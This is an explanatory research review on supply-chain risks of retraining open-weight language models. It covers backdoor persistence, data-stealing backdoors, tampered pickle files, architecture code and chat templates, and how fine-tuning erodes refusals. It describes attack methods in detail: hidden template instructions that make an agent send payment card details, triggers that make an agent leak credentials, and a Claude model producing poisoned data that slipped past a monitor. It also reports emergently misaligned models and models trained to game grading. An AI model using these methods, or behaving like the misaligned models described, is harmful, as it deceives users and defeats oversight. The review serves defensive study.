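The formula alone can't explain the fall to 70%. It predicts that clean training will weaken the backdoor only if the gradient similarity is below zero. Cui and colleagues describe the gradients as conflicting at a similarity of 0.20, but at that value the formula predicts that clean training should slightly strengthen the backdoor.

What the formula leaves out is curvature. It treats the landscape as a straight slope, which is accurate only for a very small step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Cui and colleagues include curvature in a limit on how high the backdoor loss can be after retraining:

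L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔGs

Here Δ is the largest total change in the weights, β reflects how sharply the loss can curve, s is the similarity, G is a limit on the size of the gradients, and υ is a positive constant. The benefit from alignment grows in proportion to Δ, but the damage from curvature grows with Δ², so the damage from a large enough update can outweigh the benefit.

As an invented example, suppose that moving the weights a distance d changes the backdoor loss by −0.2d + 2d². The loss falls at first, returns to its starting value at d = 0.1, and is 0.4 above it at d = 0.5. If better gradient alignment changes the first term to −0.6d, the loss returns to its starting value at d = 0.3. If the alignment stays the same but a broader basin reduces the second term to 0.25d², it returns at d = 0.8. Better-aligned gradients or a broader basin can therefore let a backdoor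 survive a larger update.

Cui and colleagues suggest that perfectly aligned gradients would leave the backdoor at least as strong as before. By their inequality, this follows only if Δ is no more than 2υG/β, so a large enough update could still weaken the backdoor even when the gradients are perfectly aligned. There are other reasons not to rely on a single measurement of similarity. The gradient of a well-learned backdoor is close to zero because the model is already near the bottom of the basin, so the effect of further training depends largely on curvature. The gradients also change as the weights change. Finally, Cui and colleagues calculated similarity from the features in the model's last layer, whereas the formula concerns the weights.

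Zhan and colleagues found that the backdoor's initial strength also matters. They compared versions of a model that had roughly the same alignment but differed in how thoroughly they had learned the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% where it had been weakest to as much as 95% where it had been strongest. When strength was about equal, better alignment generally raised the success rate too. But alignment alone is not enough, since one weakly learned backdoor with slightly positive alignment succeeded only 5% of the time after fine-tuning.

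### How much survives in practice

Cui and colleagues report that representative older methods lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, but their detailed results vary much more. The table shows attack success rates for the largest model they tested, which has 1.5 billion weights.

| How they planted the backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After further training on mathematics and programming |
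|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Trigger chosen to align the gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The edited backdoor's success rate barely fell, although it worked only about half the time to begin with. The second backdoor recovered slightly during the later training, so a low success rate after one round of clean training won't necessarily stay low.

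In the last column, the later training included some of the original clean sentiment data, a common way to stop a model forgetting its earlier task. When Cui and colleagues left this data out, the aligned backdoor's success fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell from about 88% to 81%. Restricting which weights could change, which also limits forgetting, kept the backdoor's success at 100%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems. Measures that preserve a model's useful abilities during retraining can therefore preserve a backdoor too, especially one the attacker has tied to those abilities.

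The aligned backdoor's perfect record comes from tests on small models with a harmless payload, a stock refusal. Cui and colleagues also designed the attack, chose the later tasks and ran the tests themselves. Success stayed at 98% or more when they reversed the order of training, and at 100% when they attached the backdoor to mathematics instead of sentiment. But when Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to a programming model with 7 billion weights, it kept only 52% success after clean fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an unoptimised trigger. Zhan and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they were comparing the aligned backdoor with their own method, which kept 80%.

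Their main experiments come closer to commercial practice. They used agents, which are models that act through tools, here by editing files and running commands to fix software. The trigger was a short comment in a program, which led the model to issue a command that would send the attacker a file of passwords and other credentials. The researchers tested an ordinary backdoor and a strengthened version, which they had trained further before release to make it more persistent. Before retraining, the ordinary backdoor succeeded on all the test inputs. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean examples and used reinforcement learning after that, much as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.

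| Model's weights | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Strengthened: after fine-tuning | Strengthened: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 inputs with the trigger, so differences of one or two points mean very little. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's success, and reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. Zhan and colleagues do not establish why. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the weights much less, since it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000 and its maximum step-size setting was a hundred times smaller.

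More fine-tuning helped, but how much depended on the data. For the 7-billion-weight model, 3,100 more steps on the same examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 20% to 17%. Another 3,100 steps on examples the model had not seen before lowered it to 2%. The new examples also differed in that they recorded failed attempts at the tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

As with altered images, a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a backdoor works 7% of the time and the attacker leaves the trigger in 32 different files, the chance that it works at least once is about 90%, assuming the attempts are independent.

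However, the largest model solved only 20 of 300 standard programming problems with the ordinary backdoor, down from 101 without it. A company that compared the downloaded model's scores with the published ones would have noticed that something was wrong, even if it couldn't tell what. The smaller models solved none of the problems even without a backdoor, so these results can't show whether a backdoor does similar damage to them.

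It isn't clear whether larger models keep backdoors better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding harmful documents to 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Zhan and colleagues found no steady rise with size, and their 30-billion-weight model kept less of the backdoor than their 7-billion-weight model.

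The form of the planted documents made an even bigger difference. Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% result with documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact, in ordinary prose. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the success rate was only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but does little to correct a general association that the model can apply in new settings. Developers who train from scratch can also take in such documents from the web, but a retrainer inherits the result without a chance to filter the text.

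Planting several backdoors at once can also make them harder to erase. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to try to overwrite existing backdoors, which erased about 56% of those planted alone but only about 36% of those planted in groups of two to four.

### Stealing the data used for retraining

A company's retraining data may include customers' messages, medical questions or passwords left in old programs. A malicious supplier can get at this data even if the company trains on its own machines with no outside connection, because the data shapes the weights and the company then lets outsiders question the finished model.

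*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that altered weights could capture individual fine-tuning examples so that an attacker could later reconstruct them. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could recover training questions by sending ordinary messages to the retrained model. The attack in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also needed only ordinary messages, but it was hidden in program code supplied with the model.

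| Study | Where the attack hides | Access needed after retraining | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Weights | For a text classifier, chosen numbers fed into the first layer and raw numerical outputs | Individual training examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Ordinary messages and replies | Up to 76.3% of 5,000 training questions, word for word |
| Li and colleagues | Accompanying code | Ordinary messages and replies | More than 98% of planted secrets, character for character |

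According to Zhang and colleagues, Feng and Tramèr needed much more access for text than a chatbot customer would have. Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights and reached the 76.3% figure without knowing anything about the private data. When they assumed that the attacker knew every opening word used in the training questions, the best result rose to 94.9%.

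The attack works because several widely used training programs, by default, train the model to predict the questions in the retraining data as well as the answers, so the model partly memorises the questions. Customers don't normally see these questions, because the finished model answers questions instead of writing them. Before releasing the original model, the attacker trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After a company retrains the model, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from the company's data.

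This backdoor needs retraining to work, as a latent backdoor does, whereas most backdoors have to survive it. Zhang and colleagues found that longer training could help the attacker, because the model learned the private questions better. Training only on the answers should make the attack much harder, because the model is then not directly trained to reproduce the questions.

Some of the leakage occurs even without the backdoor. In one comparison on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the instruction recovered 9.1% of the training questions with no backdoor and 39.6% with one. The attack is also conspicuous. The researchers started with a list of 50 to 300 common opening words and collected 2,000 replies for each one they judged likely to be genuine. This could mean 100,000 replies or more, which is at or above the top of the range that Arakelyan and colleagues gave for attacks that a provider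 may notice and block. Many replies also contain invented questions, which the attacker has to separate from the real ones.

Random strings such as passwords and access keys are harder to steal in this way, because they are rare and don't follow naturally from an opening word. Li and colleagues tried Zhang and colleagues' method on such secrets and recovered none. Their own attack used code that the company had to run to load the model. During training, the code searched the data for likely secrets and made the model memorise them, while keeping the reported loss looking normal. The attack could work even if the company's network was completely cut off, because the secrets came out later, in the model's replies.

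Li and colleagues inserted artificial secrets into three sets of training data, where they made up about 0.37% of the text. The attack recovered 98.38% of the secrets in programming data, 100% in medical conversations and 99.08% in business emails. Its success rate fell sharply once secrets made up more than roughly 0.67% of the text. These results support the warning that training a model locally doesn't by itself keep the data private, but they don't show that altering the weights alone is enough to steal such secrets. The results also come from a single model with 3 billion weights. Li and colleagues write that the attack works equally well on three other models, but the table meant to show this has placeholders instead of numbers.

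## What risks come with a downloaded model's files rather than its learned behaviour?

Li, Zhou and colleagues hid their attack in program code, one of several kinds of file that usually come with a downloaded model's weights. A configuration file records the model's dimensions and which code the loading software should use. That code defines the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect. A tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces that the model can process, and a chat template combines a conversation into a single text that marks who wrote each part.

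An attacker can tamper with any of a downloaded model's files. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the examples of a malicious adapter and a tokenizer that splits dangerous strings differently. Some attacks take over the computer that loads the model, while others change the model's answers. Retraining the weights doesn't repair the other files.

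### Files that run code when they load

Developers often save models with pickle, a tool built into the Python programming language. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object by writing a simple program to rebuild it. Loading the file runs that program, which can fetch functions from elsewhere on the computer and call them. A complicated model may legitimately need this, but an attacker can use it to run system commands, and the attack may finish before anyone uses the model.

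*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts code-based formats like pickle with data-based ones like safetensors. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies these numbers into memory without running any code from the file. This prevents the pickle attack, but any backdoor encoded in the weights remains. The format also does not secure the code, configuration and template in the same download. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) notes that sharing only the weights shifts trust to these other components.

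Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month (a repository is the collection of files published under one model's name). They found pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A restricted loader makes pickle safer by allowing only approved functions, but it can reject harmless models that need other functions. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. Restricted loaders can also have security flaws. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes how a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory, and potentially run code, even with PyTorch's restricted loader switched on. Digregorio and colleagues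 describe a similar flaw, disclosed in 2025, that let a file in the supposedly safe .keras format run code despite the software's safe mode.

Some models also need custom code from their repository. Hugging Face's loading libraries ask for permission before running it, through a setting called trust_remote_code. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44513*, versions of the Diffusers library before 0.38.0 could run such code even when the user had refused permission. In one variant, the library checked the files in the repository the user had named, then loaded code from a second repository it hadn't checked. GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-41* describes how an entry in a configuration file could have the same effect. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58116* reports that LLaMA-Factory, a program for retraining models, always granted the permission in versions up to 0.9.5, whatever the user's policy was.

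### Backdoors in the architecture

The backdoors in the previous section were in the model's weights, but an architectural backdoor is in the calculation that uses them. If that calculation is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ the weights, an architectural backdoor changes f, while retraining changes θ.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a direct connection from the input image to a late layer of an image classifier. Fixed arithmetic on this connection produced roughly zero for ordinary images, but when a small checkerboard appeared in the corner, it produced large numbers that disrupted the rest of the calculation. On CIFAR-10, the checkerboard cut accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

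The researchers compared the architectural backdoor with two planted in the weights, one by data poisoning and the other by direct editing. They first fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The poisoned backdoor faded slowly and the edited one disappeared after a single pass through the data, but the architectural one remained. They then replaced all the weights with random numbers and trained the same architectures to classify faces. This removed both weight-based backdoors, but the checkerboard still reduced the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor to chance.

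This persistence limited the attacker's control, since they could make the model err but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave without knowing its future weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also found that during training, a model can learn to cancel out a poorly designed backdoor that activates too often on ordinary images.

A more recent attack gives the attacker closer control. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, modified models that accept both pictures and text. If h stands for the features at one layer, the altered code replaces them with

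h′ = h + T·s

where T is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 otherwise. The list of numbers s is the difference between the model's average features when it shows the behaviour the attacker wants and when it doesn't, multiplied by a chosen strength. With "image" as the trigger word and refusal as the behaviour, a Qwen model refused every question in two test sets. A second model, LLaVA, refused 98.7% and 99.8%. Accuracy without the trigger didn't change.

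The code that detects the trigger has no trainable parameters, so Briglia and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. The backdoor's effect could still weaken, because the attacker calculated s for the original features and retraining changes the layers that respond to s.

The researchers also gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and an altered version of the code for each of two models. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the altered version of both models. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found it in one of the two models. The test was small and hurried, but the practitioners had an easier task than a company would, because they already had the right files in front of them.

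Attackers can also alter exported model files in formats such as ONNX, which store the sequence of calculations along with the weights. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used this method to make two models drop their safeguards when a trigger phrase was present. With the trigger, the models complied with 62% and 70% of the harmful test requests, up from none before. Checks that cover only the weights would miss the change. The researchers didn't test whether it survives fine-tuning.

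### Altered chat templates

A chat template is a short program that runs each time a user sends a message. An attacker can add a few lines that look for a trigger phrase and, when it appears, insert a hidden instruction into the part of the text reserved for the model's operator. The model then follows the instruction as if it came from the operator. This works even in GGUF, a data format that packs the weights and template into one file, because the attack relies on the template's normal function.

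In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on 18 models from seven families. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers whenever a question included "please answer precisely". Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and changed little when it was absent. In a second test, the instruction was to include the attacker's web link. On average, the models did so 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. None produced the link without both the altered template and the trigger.

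The researchers repeated the tests for three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. Success rates differed between engines by less than 5% on average, as expected, since all four run the template before the model receives the text.

The damage can be greater when the model is an agent. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task and set the trigger to words that appear on a payment form. In all four trials the agent sent the card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally.

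The researchers also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning. A company can catch the change by comparing the template with the original publisher's, but many companies customise templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) acknowledges that it is unknown how often attackers do this in practice.

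### Names that lead to the wrong files

Developers usually request a model by account name followed by model name. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that differs from a popular one by a letter or two and waits for someone to mistype the popular name. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites earlier research on typosquatting at Hugging Face.

If an owner gives up an account and the site lets someone else register its name, existing programs may start downloading the new owner's files, even if they have the model's original name spelled correctly. Hugging Face recommends requesting an exact version by its commit hash, an identifier computed from the repository's contents. The request should then fail if the new owner's repository doesn't contain that version. This protects a company from later substitutions, but not from choosing a malicious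 repository in the first place.

### How much a scanner's warning is worth

Scanners inspect a pickle file before anyone loads it, usually by comparing the functions it fetches with lists of safe or dangerous ones. Hugging Face's scanners include PickleScan. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 706 harmless files and nine examples of attacks.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | False alarms among the harmless files it scanned |
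|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

All three scanners failed to scan seven of the attack files, which exploited differences between how scanners and loading software find the pickle instructions. ModelScan scanned the other two but missed the attack in both. The false alarms arise because the same function can appear in both harmless and malicious files. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found all 21 harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious-looking function to rebuild one of their parts.

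The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, checks how a file uses each function. It follows the pickle instructions but records the risky ones instead of carrying them out. A language model then judges whether the record fits the normal rebuilding of a model. DITTO found all 92 malicious files in a larger collection and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. If nearly all of the 9,544 pickle-based files in the researchers' survey were harmless and DITTO performed as well on them, it would produce about 67 false alarms, compared with roughly 2,400 for PickleScan. But the collection included the files that had exposed the older scanners' weaknesses and guided DITTO's design, so DITTO may do less well against new attacks.

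DITTO handles only pickle. Digregorio and colleagues took a broader approach, running models and watching for unexpected actions such as opening files or making network connections. They report no misses and no false alarms on their test sets, which included 77,974 real model files. Their method is designed to detect attacks on the computer, not a template or architecture that only changes the model's answers.

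### How far flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues at Adelaide University studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by January 2026 in a database run by the security company Protect AI, and searched for them in public code, software packages, derived models and web applications.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
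|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, a site for sharing software | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models built on flagged ones | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The 419 derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, and 43 of the derivatives were themselves flagged. One widely used sentiment-analysis model had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

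The researchers then analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, to find the most common ways in which a flagged model's name reached a loading function. None of these patterns checked where the model came from or whether its files had changed. The conditions the code did check first were practical, such as whether the computer already had a copy. The method kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it could have missed unusual checks. It also couldn't detect checks that a company makes elsewhere, for instance before copying a model to its own servers.

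A scanner can flag a file that matches one of its rules even if nobody made the file to cause harm. Protect AI's ModelScan also flagged all 21 of the harmless "unsafe" files that Qin and colleagues inspected, so we can't tell how many of the 16,977 models are malicious. A program may also contain a model's name without ever loading the model. The most frequently referenced model was one that Hugging Face publishes for software testing. However, the search probably missed some use because it couldn't cover private code or names that a program assembles while running.

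The loading code is worrying even if most of the flagged files are harmless. Nguyen and colleagues examined 554 loading paths in more detail and judged that 553 met the conditions for the flagged problem to take effect. In 272 of them, the loading function had no built-in safeguard against malicious pickle files, and in 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. Omitting a safeguard isn't always dangerous, because the installed version may turn it on by default. But a program that accepts any pickle file with a given name would also run a malicious file that someone later substituted for the original.

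### What conversion and retraining remove

The table shows what happens to each problem when a company converts the weights to safetensors, retrains the model, or trains its own from scratch with public software.

| Source of the problem | After conversion | In a retrained copy | When training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | Absent from the new file | Usually absent from newly saved weights | Possible if the team loads outside pickle files |
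| Custom loading or architecture code | Unchanged | Passed on if the company keeps the code | Possible if the team copies public code |
| Chat template | Unchanged | Passed on if the company keeps the template | Possible if the team copies a public template |
| Flaws in loading software | Remain until an update | Remain until an update | The same, if the team uses that software |

Converting a pickle file to a safer format requires reading it first, and an ordinary loader will run any malicious instructions in the file. A company should therefore do the conversion on an isolated machine, because producing a clean file doesn't undo damage to the computer. Retraining also requires loading the original file, so even if the retrained weights no longer contain the attack, it may already have run on the machine where the company keeps its training data.

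To remove an architectural backdoor, a company has to load the weights into a clean copy of the code. An altered template also has to be replaced with a clean one. Both fixes are fairly easy when a third party has tampered with a well-known model, because the company can compare the files with the original publisher's. If the original publisher planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare with, and the company would have to examine the code or write its own.

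Teams that train from scratch avoid malicious weight files as long as they don't load anyone else's, but they seldom write all their own software. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that developers very often copy architecture code from public projects, which could let a backdoor into a model trained from scratch. Such teams also save their progress in checkpoint files and reload them later. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in how an NVIDIA library loaded checkpoints that could have given an attacker full control of the computer. Even a team that loads only its own checkpoints is exposed to this kind of flaw if an attacker can replace one.

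## What new weaknesses does retraining add?

Retraining can make a model unsafe even if the original had clean files, well-tested safeguards and no backdoor. The most studied weakness it can add is that an assistant becomes less likely to refuse requests for help with harmful activities such as fraud or malware, even when the new data contains nothing objectionable.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

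The first demonstration came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They describe ordinary fine-tuning as a search for the update Δ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ₀ + Δ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in training example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the retrained model's probability of giving that answer. If all the examples are questions about deliveries, the sum does not increase when an update also makes the model write malware on request.

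Retraining is more likely to weaken a model's refusals than to remove most inherited weaknesses. The training loss measures neither, but the examples tend to push against refusals because they all show the model answering. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations from researchers, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. If so, a small update could be enough to undo the safety training.

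In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of training against refusals by retraining Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmless requests that it had at first refused because of their wording. The retrained model failed to refuse 69% of harmful test requests in one version of the experiment and 5% in another, although it had initially refused more than 90% of the training requests in both. In the 5% version, the suspicious wording followed a predictable pattern, so the model could learn to ignore the pattern without becoming more compliant in general. The researchers deliberately constructed this data, and they found that ordinary harmless data did much less damage. Retraining on a hospital's questions about lethal doses might accidentally have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

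Qi and colleagues retrained models on ordinary public datasets, two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and one of questions about pictures (LLaVA-Instruct). They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after a single pass through the data, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got the worst score.

| Model | Retraining data | Before | After |
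|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The experiments used the officially recommended settings for Llama. Larger steps and smaller batches generally made the losses worse, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

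Both models are now old, but later work confirms that the choice of examples matters a great deal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that retraining on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful ones raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. *DataShield* (2026) ranked the examples in ordinary datasets by how much they were likely to weaken safeguards, and models retrained on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer than the originals.

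### What public fine-tunes have lost

In most of these experiments, the researchers retrained the models themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had retrained and published on Hugging Face. They focused on versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and included a few versions of larger ones. They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. The table shows the average change from the original assistant, in points out of 100, with minus signs for losses.

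| Original | Versions | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The first row overstates the loss because one of the eight Llama versions is the raw model from before Meta's assistant training, so it had no such safeguards to lose. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points on harmful requests and 0.6 on cyber misuse. Individual models also varied widely. One Qwen version lost 13 points on harmful requests, while another gained 18 but became far more likely to refuse harmless ones. A retrainer therefore can't assume that the safeguards will weaken by a typical amount, or that they will weaken at all.

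The measurements are also rough. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Three language models judged the answers, and their verdicts all matched on only 22.4% of them. One Llama version had been edited to remove its refusals, yet its score on harmful requests fell by only 1.9 points, which suggests that the tests can miss real damage. The audit is good evidence that retraining disturbs safeguards unpredictably, but it doesn't reliably show how much safety the average company's model loses.

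### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Retraining can also change how a model behaves on subjects that have little to do with the new data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or said AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to an Alignment Forum post on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the effect was especially strong in GPT-4o and Qwen-Coder-32B, and experts surveyed before publication had not expected it.

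Control experiments help explain the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the researchers says that training on secure code produced no misalignment, and that training on flawed code produced almost none when the prompts asked for the flaws and gave a reason. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment. One reading is that the model learned something general from examples of an assistant quietly harming the person it is helping. The misaligned models still refused most harmful requests, so a company that tested only refusals could miss the problem.

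A later paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reports in its conference abstract that the effect occurs in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. A single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough to cause it, so keeping the update small offers little protection.

The share of bad data affects whether retraining makes a model misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of incorrect answers. Misaligned behaviour appeared once the incorrect share reached a threshold, which was between 25% and 75% depending on the experiment. A few careless mistakes in a large dataset are therefore unlikely to cause misalignment in this way. However, an internal feature associated with misalignment became active at 5% incorrect data, when behavioural tests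 still detected no misalignment.

### Poison in the retraining data

A company's retraining data may come from contractors, customers, public collections or other models, and an attacker could exploit any of these sources. A developer that trained its model from scratch faces the same danger when it fine-tunes. Recent experiments have found gaps in three obvious precautions: inspecting the data, testing what it does, and keeping only a small share from any doubtful source.

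Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German, for a user called Michael. When they retrained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never in the tests without that name. In the same experiment with the smaller Gemma-3-4b, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

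Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists didn't show whether the German tendency belonged to the task or to the name, since the two always appeared together. In their account, the model first tied the tendency to the task because that required a smaller change, so no German appeared in ordinary conversation. The clean lists showed the same task without the tendency, which made the name the more likely explanation.

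They express this in a simple statistical model. The fraction of the tendency that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the tendency to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises it to about 0.76, but adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. This fits an experiment in which general instructions replaced the clean lists and the German answers disappeared. The formula fails for very large amounts of poison, however. It predicts almost no effect without clean data, yet Gemma answered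 in German 74% of the time in one run after training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

Hidden signals in number lists pass between models only if both start from the same weights, which an attacker can easily arrange when the target is a retrained public model. But the broader effect doesn't require shared starting weights. Clarke and colleagues also trained models on 600 answers containing archaic bird names from an 1838 book, again for a user called Michael. With these answers alone, the models adopted a nineteenth-century manner in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean answers containing bird names still in use raised this to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma.

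The effect was smaller for a harmful behaviour, in which the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of its work under a system prompt that asked it to. Qwen trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples were poisoned and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%, though it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. Clarke and colleagues took these rates at the worst point of each training run. They used small models and mostly LoRA adapters, and when they fully retrained Gemma on the number lists, the German answers usually disappeared later in training. Still, a company that tests a supplier's dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that the dataset is harmless. The company needs to test the model trained on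 the final mixture, and even then it may not know what triggers the behaviour.

Screening the examples for harmful content has limits too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor. The monitor resembled those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. An outside attacker would rarely get so much practice against a company's private monitor, and Anthropic also uses other defences. But many companies probably screen their data with widely available tools, which an attacker can also obtain and practise against.

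Removing suspicious training examples may not stop a model from learning the traits they teach. Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026). Two of the traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the training answers. Having a different model answer small sets of prompts removed these traits, but deleting those prompts did not, which suggests that the remaining answers still carried the traits. A company that buys or generates training answers should therefore record which model wrote them.

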